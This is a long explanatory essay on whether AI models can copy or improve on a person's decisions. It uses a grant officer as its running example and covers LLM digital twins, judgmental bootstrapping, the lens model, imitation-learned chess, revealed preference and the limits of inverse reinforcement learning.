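- *Stereotyping.* The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model with only the demographic facts.
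- *Representation bias.* Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- *Ideological bias.* The twins were more trusting of other people than their humans were, and also more accepting of technology, including algorithms that select job applicants.
- *Hyper-rationality.* The twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and to avoid common mistakes in reasoning.

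Twin-2K-500 includes an example of the last problem. In one question, participants choose whether to take a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death, to protect against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the models with reported figures. A copy of the grant officer with all five distortions would resemble a typical foundation employee, except that it would never get tired and would have read everything.

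Some distortions are easier to reduce than others. When Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests, twins given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61%. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. Besides the newer model, one likely reason Park's twins did better than Peng's is that they predicted survey attitudes from other survey attitudes, whereas Peng's predicted reactions to unfamiliar material from information such as personality tests.

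### The part that belongs to one person

Ahn and colleagues break a person's answer to a question into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's leaning on this question + noise

For the grant officer, the average answer is what officers in general would do with a request. Her general tendency might be to judge a little more strictly than her colleagues, and her leaning on this question might be to favor children's music projects or distrust one kind of budget. Noise is the part of her decision that would change if she saw the request again.

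The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 make it possible to estimate how much each part matters. Of the variation around the average answers:

| Part | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
| Leaning on the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

A perfect predictor could therefore explain 61.2% of the variation. The twins explained 5.3%, or about 9% of that amount.

The twins captured about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their leanings on particular questions. Those leanings are real and fairly stable, since a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of them.

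The twins do contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions in Peng's studies among participants, the share of variation the predictions explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The records contain more information than the language model extracts, since a simple regression trained on other participants' answers to the same question explained 9% of the variation in Peng's studies and 15% in Twin-2K-500. But 15% is still far below 61%, which suggests that much of what makes someone answer a particular question in their own way is not in the questionnaires.

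How closely a model can predict a person's decisions also depends on the question. The leanings that the twins recovered made up 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about the policies people support, but only 0.4% on 29 questions from other tasks.

Fine-tuning can make twins look more human without making them more accurate about individuals. In Peng's studies, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the twins then captured less than half as much of people's particular leanings as before. Fine-tuning did improve the model in Park's study, but that model had trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting.

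*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. Each experiment compares two versions of a question. In the framing experiment, people take more risks when the wording describes the outcomes as losses instead of gains. The twins reproduced this well, with an effect of 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for humans. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the twins could tell who was unusually cautious or bold among people who had seen the same version. The correlation was 0.003, and the median across the experiments was 0.028.

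Even the strongest correlation, 0.26, could reduce the variance of an estimate by at most 6.7%. In simulations of studies that had recruited 90% of their planned participants, the twins could never make up for the missing 10%. The best model's average correlation rose to 0.22 on questions about political parties, where a person's own party is relevant. Longer descriptions of the person did not reliably help.

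A twin of the grant officer could fail in the same way, by approving the right share of newcomers but mostly different ones than she would.

Averages can also hide poor results for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's social media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave scores close to the middle or did well at only one end of the scale. More text did not consistently reduce the errors.

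Past decisions of the same kind seem more useful than general facts about a person. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 young smokers, who each judged ten messages about quitting. Models without a person's earlier ratings predicted at most 39% of the ratings exactly. Given a profile and seven of the person's ratings, the best models predicted 45% to 49% of the remaining ratings exactly. Part of the gain may come from learning who gives generous ratings. The result is still encouraging for decision logs, which consist of past decisions of the same kind.

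### Decisions with something at stake

The economic games in Park's study are a small test of whether twins can predict choices that cost money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Adding the interviews and surveys did not make the twins more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.29 for twins with the full record. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21, and the correlation between the two rounds was 0.90, so inconsistency can't explain most of the twins' failure.

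Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how these translate into behavior when there are incentives. Survey respondents can say that newcomers deserve a chance without giving anything up, but when the officer funds a newcomer in October, another applicant may go without. People may also give answers that make them look good, and Peng and colleagues found that the twins did worse on questions where this pressure was strong. Survey questions also include all the information respondents need to answer them, whereas the officer can telephone an applicant or put a request aside.

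These are reasons to doubt that accuracy on surveys carries over to real decisions, but they don't show that a clone trained on a log would do worse. A log records what the person did when the decision had real consequences, and it may contain hundreds of similar cases.

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions against real decisions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying and selling shares in the possible outcomes. It follows 2,000 wallets, the accounts that hold the shares. The belief task is to predict which outcome a wallet will end up backing in a market. The trade task is to predict whether a wallet's next transaction will be a purchase or a sale, and how large it will be.

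Without any history, accuracy was about 53% on both tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much better with a history, but the best form of history depended on the task:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Outcome backed | Purchase or sale |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet's recent history | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| A written profile of the wallet | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Examples from other wallets | 71.0% | 68.9% |

According to Yang and colleagues, this is because the final position reflects fairly stable tendencies, which a profile can summarize, while a single trade depends on timing and recent events. A profile of the grant officer might likewise include her preference for youth projects and her wariness of newcomers with large budgets, which would help predict which projects she will support over a year. Knowing that she has approved six requests since lunch and has little money left may be more useful for predicting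 what she does this afternoon.

The gains over 53% are large but hard to place on the scale used for the officer. The main results don't include a baseline of guessing each wallet's most common action, so some of the improvement may come from learning that a wallet mostly buys. There is also no retest, because no trader faces the same market at the same moment twice. A wallet isn't necessarily one person, since several people may share it or a program may run it. Yang and colleagues left out data from 2026 because trading volume rose sharply in January, plausibly due to automated activity.

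An average score also counts every mistake equally. Suppose 300 of the officer's 400 requests are routine and 100 are difficult. A clone that gets 80% of the routine ones right and 48% of the difficult ones scores 72% overall, even though it does slightly worse than a coin toss on the requests where her judgment matters most.

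## Can a model of a person decide better than the person?

In the earlier example, always giving the grant officer's usual answer predicted her decisions better than her own second sitting did, because it left out her noise. If her usual answers are good, leaving out the noise should also lead to better results. Judgmental bootstrapping applies this idea by replacing the judge with an equation fitted to the judge's past judgments. Dawes chose the name because forecasters seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. The statistical method called bootstrapping is unrelated.

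To say that a model decides better than the person, researchers need a standard other than the person's own decisions, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's later grades. For the officer, suppose that the foundation funds all 400 requests for one year as an experiment. She scores each request from 0 to 10 for how well she expects the project to go, and an evaluator later scores the finished projects. Bootstrapping her takes three steps:

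1. She scores a set of requests using the information she normally has. Armstrong recommends more than 100 cases if they are real, or at least 20 if the researchers construct them so that the cues vary independently.
2. A statistician fits a regression equation to her scores, as in policy capturing.
3. For each new request, the equation's prediction replaces her score.

The evaluator's scores only serve to check afterwards whether the officer or her equation came closer.

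### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. People can't see the outcome itself, only cues that are related to it. Researchers therefore fit two regressions to the same cues, one for the outcome Yₑ and one for the judgment Yₛ:

Yₑ = Ŷₑ + zₑ

Yₛ = Ŷₛ + zₛ

Here Ŷₑ and Ŷₛ are the best linear predictions from the cues, and zₑ and zₛ are whatever the predictions miss. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the standard formula for how accurate the judge is:

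rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- **rₐ**, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- **Rₑ**, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and their best linear prediction. It is low if the cues say little about how projects turn out.
- **Rₛ**, consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and the equation fitted to them.
- **G**, matching, is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is 1 if the officer weighs the cues in the right proportions.
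- **C** is the correlation between zₑ and zₛ, the parts that the two equations miss.

The formula holds because regression residuals are uncorrelated with the cues. The covariance of Yₑ and Yₛ therefore reduces to two terms, the covariance of Ŷₑ with Ŷₛ and that of zₑ with zₛ. Dividing both by the standard deviations of Yₑ and Yₛ gives the two terms of the formula.

When the equation replaces the judge, Ŷₛ takes the place of Yₛ. Then zₛ disappears, Rₛ becomes 1, and the accuracy is G·Rₑ. The gain from bootstrapping is

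G·Rₑ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is what the equation gains by being consistent. The second is what it loses by ignoring everything outside the weighted cues.

Suppose that G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.7 and Rₛ is 0.75:

| | C = 0 | C = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer (rₐ) | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Her equation (G·Rₑ) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With these values, the officer beats her equation if C is above about 0.30.

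C stands for valid knowledge that the model leaves out. She may be able to tell from the cover letter whether an applicant has thought the project through, which the log doesn't record. Or she may know that a large budget is a bad sign from a newcomer but not from anyone else, which a simple weighted sum can't express. A whim also makes her depart from the model, but it doesn't raise C, because it is unrelated to how the project turns out.

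A low Rₛ is therefore hard to interpret. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) treats 1 − Rₛ² as an estimate of noise, which would be 44% of the variation in the officer's scores. But if C is 0.4, at least 16% of that remainder must be stable knowledge, since pure noise can't correlate with anything. Giving her some requests twice would help to separate noise from knowledge. Doherty and colleagues also point out that the equation doesn't measure bias in the level of scores, because correlations ignore averages. If she rated every project two points too high, rₐ would not change.

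### Clinicians, admissions committees and army interviewers

Goldberg tested the method on 29 clinical experts, who used 11 scores from a psychological test, the MMPI, to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. He fitted a model to each expert's judgments of 123 patients and tested it on 738 others, repeating this for seven samples. The models were more accurate than their experts in 79% of comparisons.

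The percentage of wins doesn't measure the size of the gain. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) calculated gains for a related analysis by Einhorn, in which 29 clinicians also diagnosed patients from MMPI profiles. The difference in correlation was 0.02 in the models' favor for one set of profiles and 0.05 in the clinicians' favor for another. Models of bank loan officers who predicted corporate bankruptcies beat 72% of the officers. Armstrong calls this gain large, but Kaufmann and Wittmann put it at 0.03.

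In 1971, Dawes published a study of admissions to the University of Oregon's doctoral program in psychology. The committee rated applicants on a six-step scale from "reject now" to "offer fellowship". A regression equation using test scores, grades and a few other cues correlated 0.78 with the committee's ratings of 384 applicants. The committee admitted nobody whom the equation placed in the bottom 55%, so the equation could have screened out those applicants without changing who was admitted. After a year, the equation's correlation with how well the admitted students were doing was about twice the committee's, but that comparison covers only 19 students, so chance could have affected it a great deal. Kaufmann and Wittmann, who list 111 judgments for this study, report a gain of 0.06.

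Armstrong's review covers eleven comparisons of this kind. The model was more accurate than the person in eight, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. The clearest success was a study by Wiggins and Kohen, in which 98 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 110 others. Each of the 98 was less accurate than their own model, and most of the models were also more accurate than the best student predictor. In five of the eleven studies, including this one, the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit them, which may make the models look somewhat more accurate than they are.

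Most of these studies are about predictions, but a few looked at business decisions. According to Armstrong, Bowman found that regressions fitted to managers' past production and staffing decisions would have improved on those decisions in three of four companies. Kunreuther estimated that an electronics firm could have kept 25% less stock and still given better service by following a two-variable model of its planning. In a simulated production problem, none of the 86 managers did better than the model of his own decisions.

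The one study in which models did worse than the people they imitated used data from the Israeli army. Interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on six traits and gave each an overall score for the probability of success. Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman compared these scores with offenses such as desertion over the next three years. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.230 with the outcome, compared with 0.216 for models of the interviewers. Armstrong's explanation is that the interviewers gave credit for independence, which has little to do with discipline, so the models consistently applied a wrong rule.

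This can't be the whole explanation. A wrong rule means a low G, which reduces the judge's accuracy as well as the model's. If C is zero, a low G shrinks the model's gain toward zero, but the model is less accurate than the judge only if G is negative. Unless errors in estimating the weights account for the difference, the interviewers must have noticed something useful that the six ratings did not capture.

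### The average gain, and who gets it

A meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth pooled almost 320,000 judgments from 259 tasks in 78 papers. On average, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and the predictions of their models had a correlation of 0.64. Another meta-analysis, by Kaufmann and Wittmann, covered 52 tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback.

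| Average gain in correlation | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and Wittmann |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The models of experts were hardly better than the experts. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages suggest why. When the experts' figures are put into the lens model equation, inconsistency lowers their accuracy by about 0.09, but knowledge that their models leave out raises it by about 0.06. C, which measures that knowledge, averages 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. The models' gain over the judges was also smaller when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.05), as an officer who telephones applicants does, than when researchers gave them the values (0.10).

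The difference between experts and novices is less certain than it looks in the table. Kaufmann and Wittmann's 95% confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10. When they corrected a somewhat smaller set of tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17).

Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks in which the model was ahead, but only 35 of the 52 tasks in their list of individual results show a gain. Another 6 show no difference to two decimal places, and 11 show a loss. The largest losses, from 0.14 to 0.19, were in a study where clinicians and students estimated people's IQs from summaries of their responses to inkblots. Those figures are unreliable because the study used ten cues and only 30 profiles. Models also did worse than polygraph examiners at judging whether someone was lying (by 0.06),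 family doctors at deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant (by 0.05), and insurance managers at choosing salespeople (by 0.08). Armstrong's review of the same insurance study reports a negligible gain instead.

In four weather-forecasting tasks, the difference was zero. Karelaia and Hogarth cite that study as an example of remarkably accurate judgment, and Armstrong notes that experienced forecasters get good feedback. If a judge is almost perfectly consistent, 1 − Rₛ is close to zero, so the model has almost nothing to improve.

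### Do the person's own weights matter?

The usual explanation for these gains is that the equation keeps the judge's expertise and removes the noise. If so, an equation with the judge's weights should do better than one with other weights.

Dawes and Corrigan tested this by reanalyzing four of the bootstrapping studies, including Goldberg's and the one on graduate admissions. They put all the cues on a common scale, gave them equal weights, and added or subtracted each one according to whether it should raise or lower the prediction. The resulting equations predicted the outcomes better than the models of the judges did.

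*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports how well a linear model with equal weights did on the admissions data. Such a model is called improper because its weights aren't chosen by an optimal method; models with intuitive or random weights are improper too. Equal weights on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, while the committee's judgments correlated 0.19. Adding Kaufmann and Wittmann's gain of 0.06 puts a model of the committee's judgments at about 0.25. Equal weights also beat weights that Dawes had fitted to the outcomes of half the students and tested on the others. He had already made a stronger claim in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), subtitled "the superiority of random linear models to real judges".

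Part of the reason is that cues often overlap. Suppose that a good record and a small request both predict a successful project, that the record matters three times as much, and that the two cues correlate 0.5 with each other. An equation that weighs them equally still correlates 0.96 with the ideal one. For the officer's G to be as low as 0.8, she would have to give the size of the request about five times as much weight as the record. With Rₑ at 0.7, the three ways of scoring requests compare as follows:

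| | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| The officer, if C = 0 | 0.42 |
| Her equation | 0.56 |
| Equal weights | 0.67 |

Slightly more than half of the improvement from 0.42 to 0.67 comes from making her consistent, and the rest comes from dropping her weights. A judge with better weights would gain less from dropping them, and in the published studies G averages 0.81. But the result suggests that a model can succeed without capturing someone's expertise. The gain seems to come mostly from consistency and from choosing sensible cues. An expert still has to choose those cues and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Equal weights would not have fixed the corn judges' score card, since most of its items had little to do with yield.

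A model can also judge better than a person when it uses the weights that the person reports. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, six people learned to judge the "worth" of colored ellipses. Their judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct values, on average. Models fitted to those judgments reached 0.89, and so did models using the weights that the judges said they used. Stated weights did worse at predicting people's decisions in a study, described by Doherty and colleagues, of professors who set salaries for hypothetical colleagues. For each of the 40 professors who also stated their weights, an equation fitted to their decisions predicted their other decisions better. So the exact weights matter more for copying someone than for getting good outcomes.

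Armstrong recommends fitting a model to outcomes rather than to a person's judgments when there are enough data on outcomes. In a study of advertising sales at *Time* magazine, such a model was more accurate than models of the managers' forecasts. Bootstrapping, which models the person's judgments, is mainly useful when outcome data are missing, as with a new product or a new kind of grant, but then nobody can check whether the model is better than the person.

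Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, simulated this situation with a subject for which they had the answers. In a preregistered experiment, 1,440 Americans estimated the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year, without feedback. For each person and city, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the 12 estimates and replaced them with the curve's values. This reduced the average error of about 16.1°F by 0.75°F. Half the participants had also been able to look at the temperatures of an American city of their choice. Their average error was 12.7°F, and the curve reduced it by 0.63°F.

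Both reductions were around 5%. They were largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, where people's estimates were worst, and there was no clear effect for American cities. Averaging each person's estimates for the months before and after worked about as well as the curve, so the benefit doesn't depend on a sophisticated model of the person. The curve also relies on the researchers' knowledge that temperatures change gradually over the year. It can't help much with a stable error. If someone thinks July is hot in Sydney, their smoothed curve will still have a hot July. Seeing another city's temperatures lowered the error by 3.4°, several times as much as smoothing did.

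### One person's errors and many people's

Chess programs that learn by imitation have shown the same effect more dramatically. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three language-model-style networks on moves from Lichess games, the first using only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not outperform the players it learned from.

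This came from how the networks chose their moves. A setting called the temperature controls how a network uses the probabilities it gives to possible moves. At temperature 1 it picks each move with its given probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert it learned from. It behaves like an expert drawn at random, so its expected score is the experts' average, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Near temperature 0 it acts like a majority vote, which picks the good move if weak players blunder in different ways but often find the same good move.

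The advantage came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature of the 1000-rated network raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They also found less variety in the stronger players' moves.

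A vote can also work for a single person. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one expert knows the best choice but sometimes picks at random, a low temperature removes the random picks. This is another form of judgmental bootstrapping, and it removes only noise. Suppose each of the 400 requests has a right decision, the officer's usual decision is right for 80% of them, and she gives her usual decision 90% of the time. Other officers are equally good and noisy.

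| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The officer | 74% |
| A model that always gives her usual decision | 80% |
| A majority of nine officers who are usually wrong about different requests | 94% |
| A majority of nine officers who are usually wrong about the same requests | 80% |

The model of one officer can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many of her decisions it learns from, because nothing in her record shows which of her usual decisions are wrong. Adding her colleagues' decisions helps only if they make mistakes on different requests. If her usual decision were right for only 40% of requests, the model would be right 40% of the time and she would be right 42% of the time, because her lapses would sometimes lead her to the right decision.

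In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of experts affects a model trained on their writing. They made up facts about a fictional world and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of those facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, though, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

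Real experts often share misconceptions, which voting doesn't remove. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still beat its sources if people write more about what they know than about what they don't, because correct answers then outnumber mistakes on each topic. With enough experts, this brought accuracy close to 100% even when each knew 10% of the facts or fewer. They also tested whether a model could combine two experts' knowledge to answer questions that neither could answer alone. The model did worse at this, getting 34% right compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, though it got over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Both gains depend on data from other experts, which a model trained only on one officer's log doesn't have.

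Few digital twins learn from one person alone. A twin built on a general language model draws on what millions of people have written, much as Maia4All draws on other players' games. This may be partly why twins avoid some of the reasoning mistakes made by the people they copy. Noise reduction may also play a role, but it can't correct a mistake the person would make every time. In that case the right answer must come from other people, and giving it makes the twin a less accurate copy.

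## Do a person's choices reveal what they want?

Removing the noise from the grant officer's decisions leaves the decisions she usually makes, including the wrong ones. To correct those, a system needs some information about what she is trying to achieve, which her log doesn't record. Preference inference means estimating her goals from the decisions themselves. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1930s.

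### Revealed preference

Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers without asking what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the first. This works only if her choices are consistent with each other, which they sometimes aren't.

Suppose that in spring a music project costs the foundation $1,000 and a sports project $2,000. The officer spends $10,000 on two music projects and four sports projects. By fall the prices have swapped, and she spends $10,000 on four music projects and two sports projects. Each time, the other season's combination would have cost only $8,000, so her spring choice suggests that she prefers the spring combination, and her fall choice suggests that she prefers the fall one. No utility function that rises with the number of projects can explain both choices.

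Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases could have come from someone maximizing a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no contradiction of this kind, meaning a cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict (as stated in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, 2024). Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. When people violate it, researchers can still measure how far they are from exact maximization, which is the subject of *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024). On one common index, critical cost efficiency, the officer's two purchases score 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we assume she wasted a fifth of each budget.

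Passing Afriat's test shows that a person acts as if she were maximizing something, but usually not what she is maximizing. According to Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, a finite number of choices may fit several rankings of the options. The officer's log of approvals and refusals can hardly fail such a test, because she never chooses between the same two options twice. If we assign a value of 1 to whatever she decided on each request and 0 to the alternative, she maximized value in all 400 decisions.

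The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that even consistent choices can fail to show what makes a person better off. People sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right although it leaves them worse off. An officer who turns down her home town's brass band out of fairness is choosing against something she wants. Weakness of will can also lead people to choose what is worse for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that correctly predicted all of this person's smoking could still be wrong about what they value.

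### Choosing with errors

Most work on preference inference allows for some mistakes. In the standard noisy-choice model, often called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a decision d rises with its utility u(d):

P(d) = exp(β · u(d)) / sum of exp(β · u(d′)) over all options d′

The number β describes how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect maximization. If the only options are to approve or decline, and Δ is the utility of approving minus the utility of declining, the formula becomes

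P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Suppose the officer approves 90% of requests of a certain kind. Then exp(−βΔ) must be 1/9, so βΔ is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The approval rate fixes this product and nothing else:

| β | Δ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10 | She cares a lot but chooses carelessly |
| 2.2 | 1 | She cares less and chooses carefully |
| −1 | −2.2 | She would rather decline, and tends to pick what she likes less |

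Researchers exclude the last row by requiring β to be positive. If they also assume that β is the same for every request, they can compare strengths of preference. An approval rate of 70% gives a product of about 0.85, so the officer would favor the 90% group about 2.6 times as strongly as the 70% group. But she may read some kinds of request late in the day, with less care, and could then have a strong preference even though her approval rate is close to 50%.

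The 90% also has to come from a group of similar requests, and the model will treat any reason missing from the log as noise.

### From single choices to sequences

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, makes the same kind of inference from sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number for how good each step is, and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts from the policy and searches for the reward. In the noisy-choice formula, the long-run value Q of an action takes the place of utility:

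Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and R is the reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, relative to the same reward now. An algorithm can start with a guess at the reward, predict how someone with that reward would act, compare the prediction with the log, and adjust the reward until the two match.

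Suppose the officer declines a request in March because approving it would use up the money for a July festival, which is worth 10 to her. If she chooses perfectly and γ is 0.9 per month, the festival is worth 6.6 to her in March, so the request must be worth less than that. If γ is 0.8, it must be worth less than 4.1. Interpreting one refusal therefore requires knowing how patient she is and what she thought would happen to the budget.

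Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that most IRL methods use one of three models of the chooser. The first treats the person as optimal. The second is the noisy-choice model with Q. In the third, maximal causal entropy, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions varied.

How much a wrong model matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that for imitation, the reward need not match the person's real intentions as long as it helps to reproduce the behavior. It must match them if a system is to pursue the officer's goals by means she hasn't used herself.

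### One log and several opposite explanations

The row with β = −1 in the table was a small example of a general problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even complete knowledge of someone's behavior doesn't settle what they want. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who reviewed judgmental bootstrapping.) Their argument goes as follows:

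1. A person's policy π comes from a reward R, which is what they want, and a planner p, which covers every way they turn wants into actions, including their biases. In symbols, π = p(R).
2. An observer sees only the policy. Suppose the observer knows it perfectly and can predict what the person would do in any situation.
3. For every possible reward, there is a planner that produces this policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Behavior alone therefore excludes no reward at all.
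4. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.
5. No explanation can be much simpler than π, because applying its planner to its reward gives π.
6. Some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than π, because a few lines of code can build them from it.
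7. A reasonable explanation is more complex, because it also contains information about which decisions were mistakes, and how bad they were.
8. A preference for simplicity therefore favors the absurd explanations.

For the officer, these explanations all produce the same 400 decisions:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a system serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that help people | Sensibly, with some mistakes | Fund the most helpful projects |
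| Projects that help nobody | She picks what she likes least, with the same mistakes | Fund the least helpful projects |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything at all |
| To make exactly the decisions she makes | Perfectly | Copy her |

A system that accepted the last explanation would become a behavioral clone. The explanation that the officer wants to help nobody differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The two are therefore about equally simple, whatever the sensible explanation turns out to be.

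Step 7 is the weakest part of the argument, and Mindermann and Armstrong call it a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the mirror image doesn't depend on step 7, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't pick out the sensible explanation, at least in any language where adding the minus signs is easy.

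Collecting more decisions wouldn't help, since step 2 already assumes the observer has all of them. Without further assumptions, whatever policy a system adopts, some reward that fits the log would make that policy's loss at least half of the greatest possible loss.

Nobody thinks the officer wants her grants to fail. People often agree about what someone else wants, and Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Assuming that the officer is roughly rational rules out the possibility that she wants her grants to fail. It doesn't settle whether she declines newcomers because she distrusts them or because she is hurrying through forty requests in an afternoon. Both explanations are ordinary, but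 they lead to different conclusions about whether she would want the brass band to get its grant.

### The "easy" problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a related point informally in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined giving a system unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy version because data and computation are unlimited, but he thought the general case was still far from solved.

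He argued that a perfectly accurate model of someone's behavior only lets a system mimic that person. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of their errors, which determines what it should keep and what it should throw out. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he wrote. Judgmental bootstrapping also has an error model, but a crude one that counts everything the equation misses as a mistake, even when the judge was right.

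Machine learning normally improves a model by making it predict better. Christiano observed that this gives no guidance on which of a person's choices are mistakes, because a model that treats a refusal as a mistake and one that treats it as a preference may both predict it. He also doubted that there is always a right answer, since people are not rational agents with random errors added, and progress in cognitive science might show only that the question wasn't well defined.

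He accepted that simple error models can work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving to a destination, but expected them to fail for designing a city or running a company. Screening small grants probably falls somewhere in between. The decisions are repetitive and the sums are small, but it is much harder to tell whether a project is worthwhile than whether a car has arrived.

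### When the model of the chooser is slightly wrong

Every model of how people choose is at least somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors do harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked this out for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. If a system assumes that the person is optimal, their results guarantee nothing when she isn't. The noisy-choice model is more forgiving:

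| What is wrong about the noisy-choice model | What the system can still learn |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of errors, though the best action is still the likeliest | Which policies are best |
| The best action is not the likeliest | No guarantee |
| The discount rate, or what the person's actions lead to | No guarantee |

Ordinary slips therefore do little damage, but consistent mistakes mislead the system. Suppose the officer wants to fund newcomers like the brass band but in her hurry declines nine out of ten. A system that is built to assume she picks what she wants 90% of the time will count each refusal as evidence that she doesn't want to fund them. Starting from even odds, three refusals in a row make that conclusion 729 times as likely as the truth, and more data only makes the system more confident in it.

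In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even a very small error in the discount rate can lead to a large error in what the system learns. In the 2023 paper, they had expected a small error to have a small effect. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for exact opposites. However small the error in the discount rate, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. The same is true of errors about what actions lead to.

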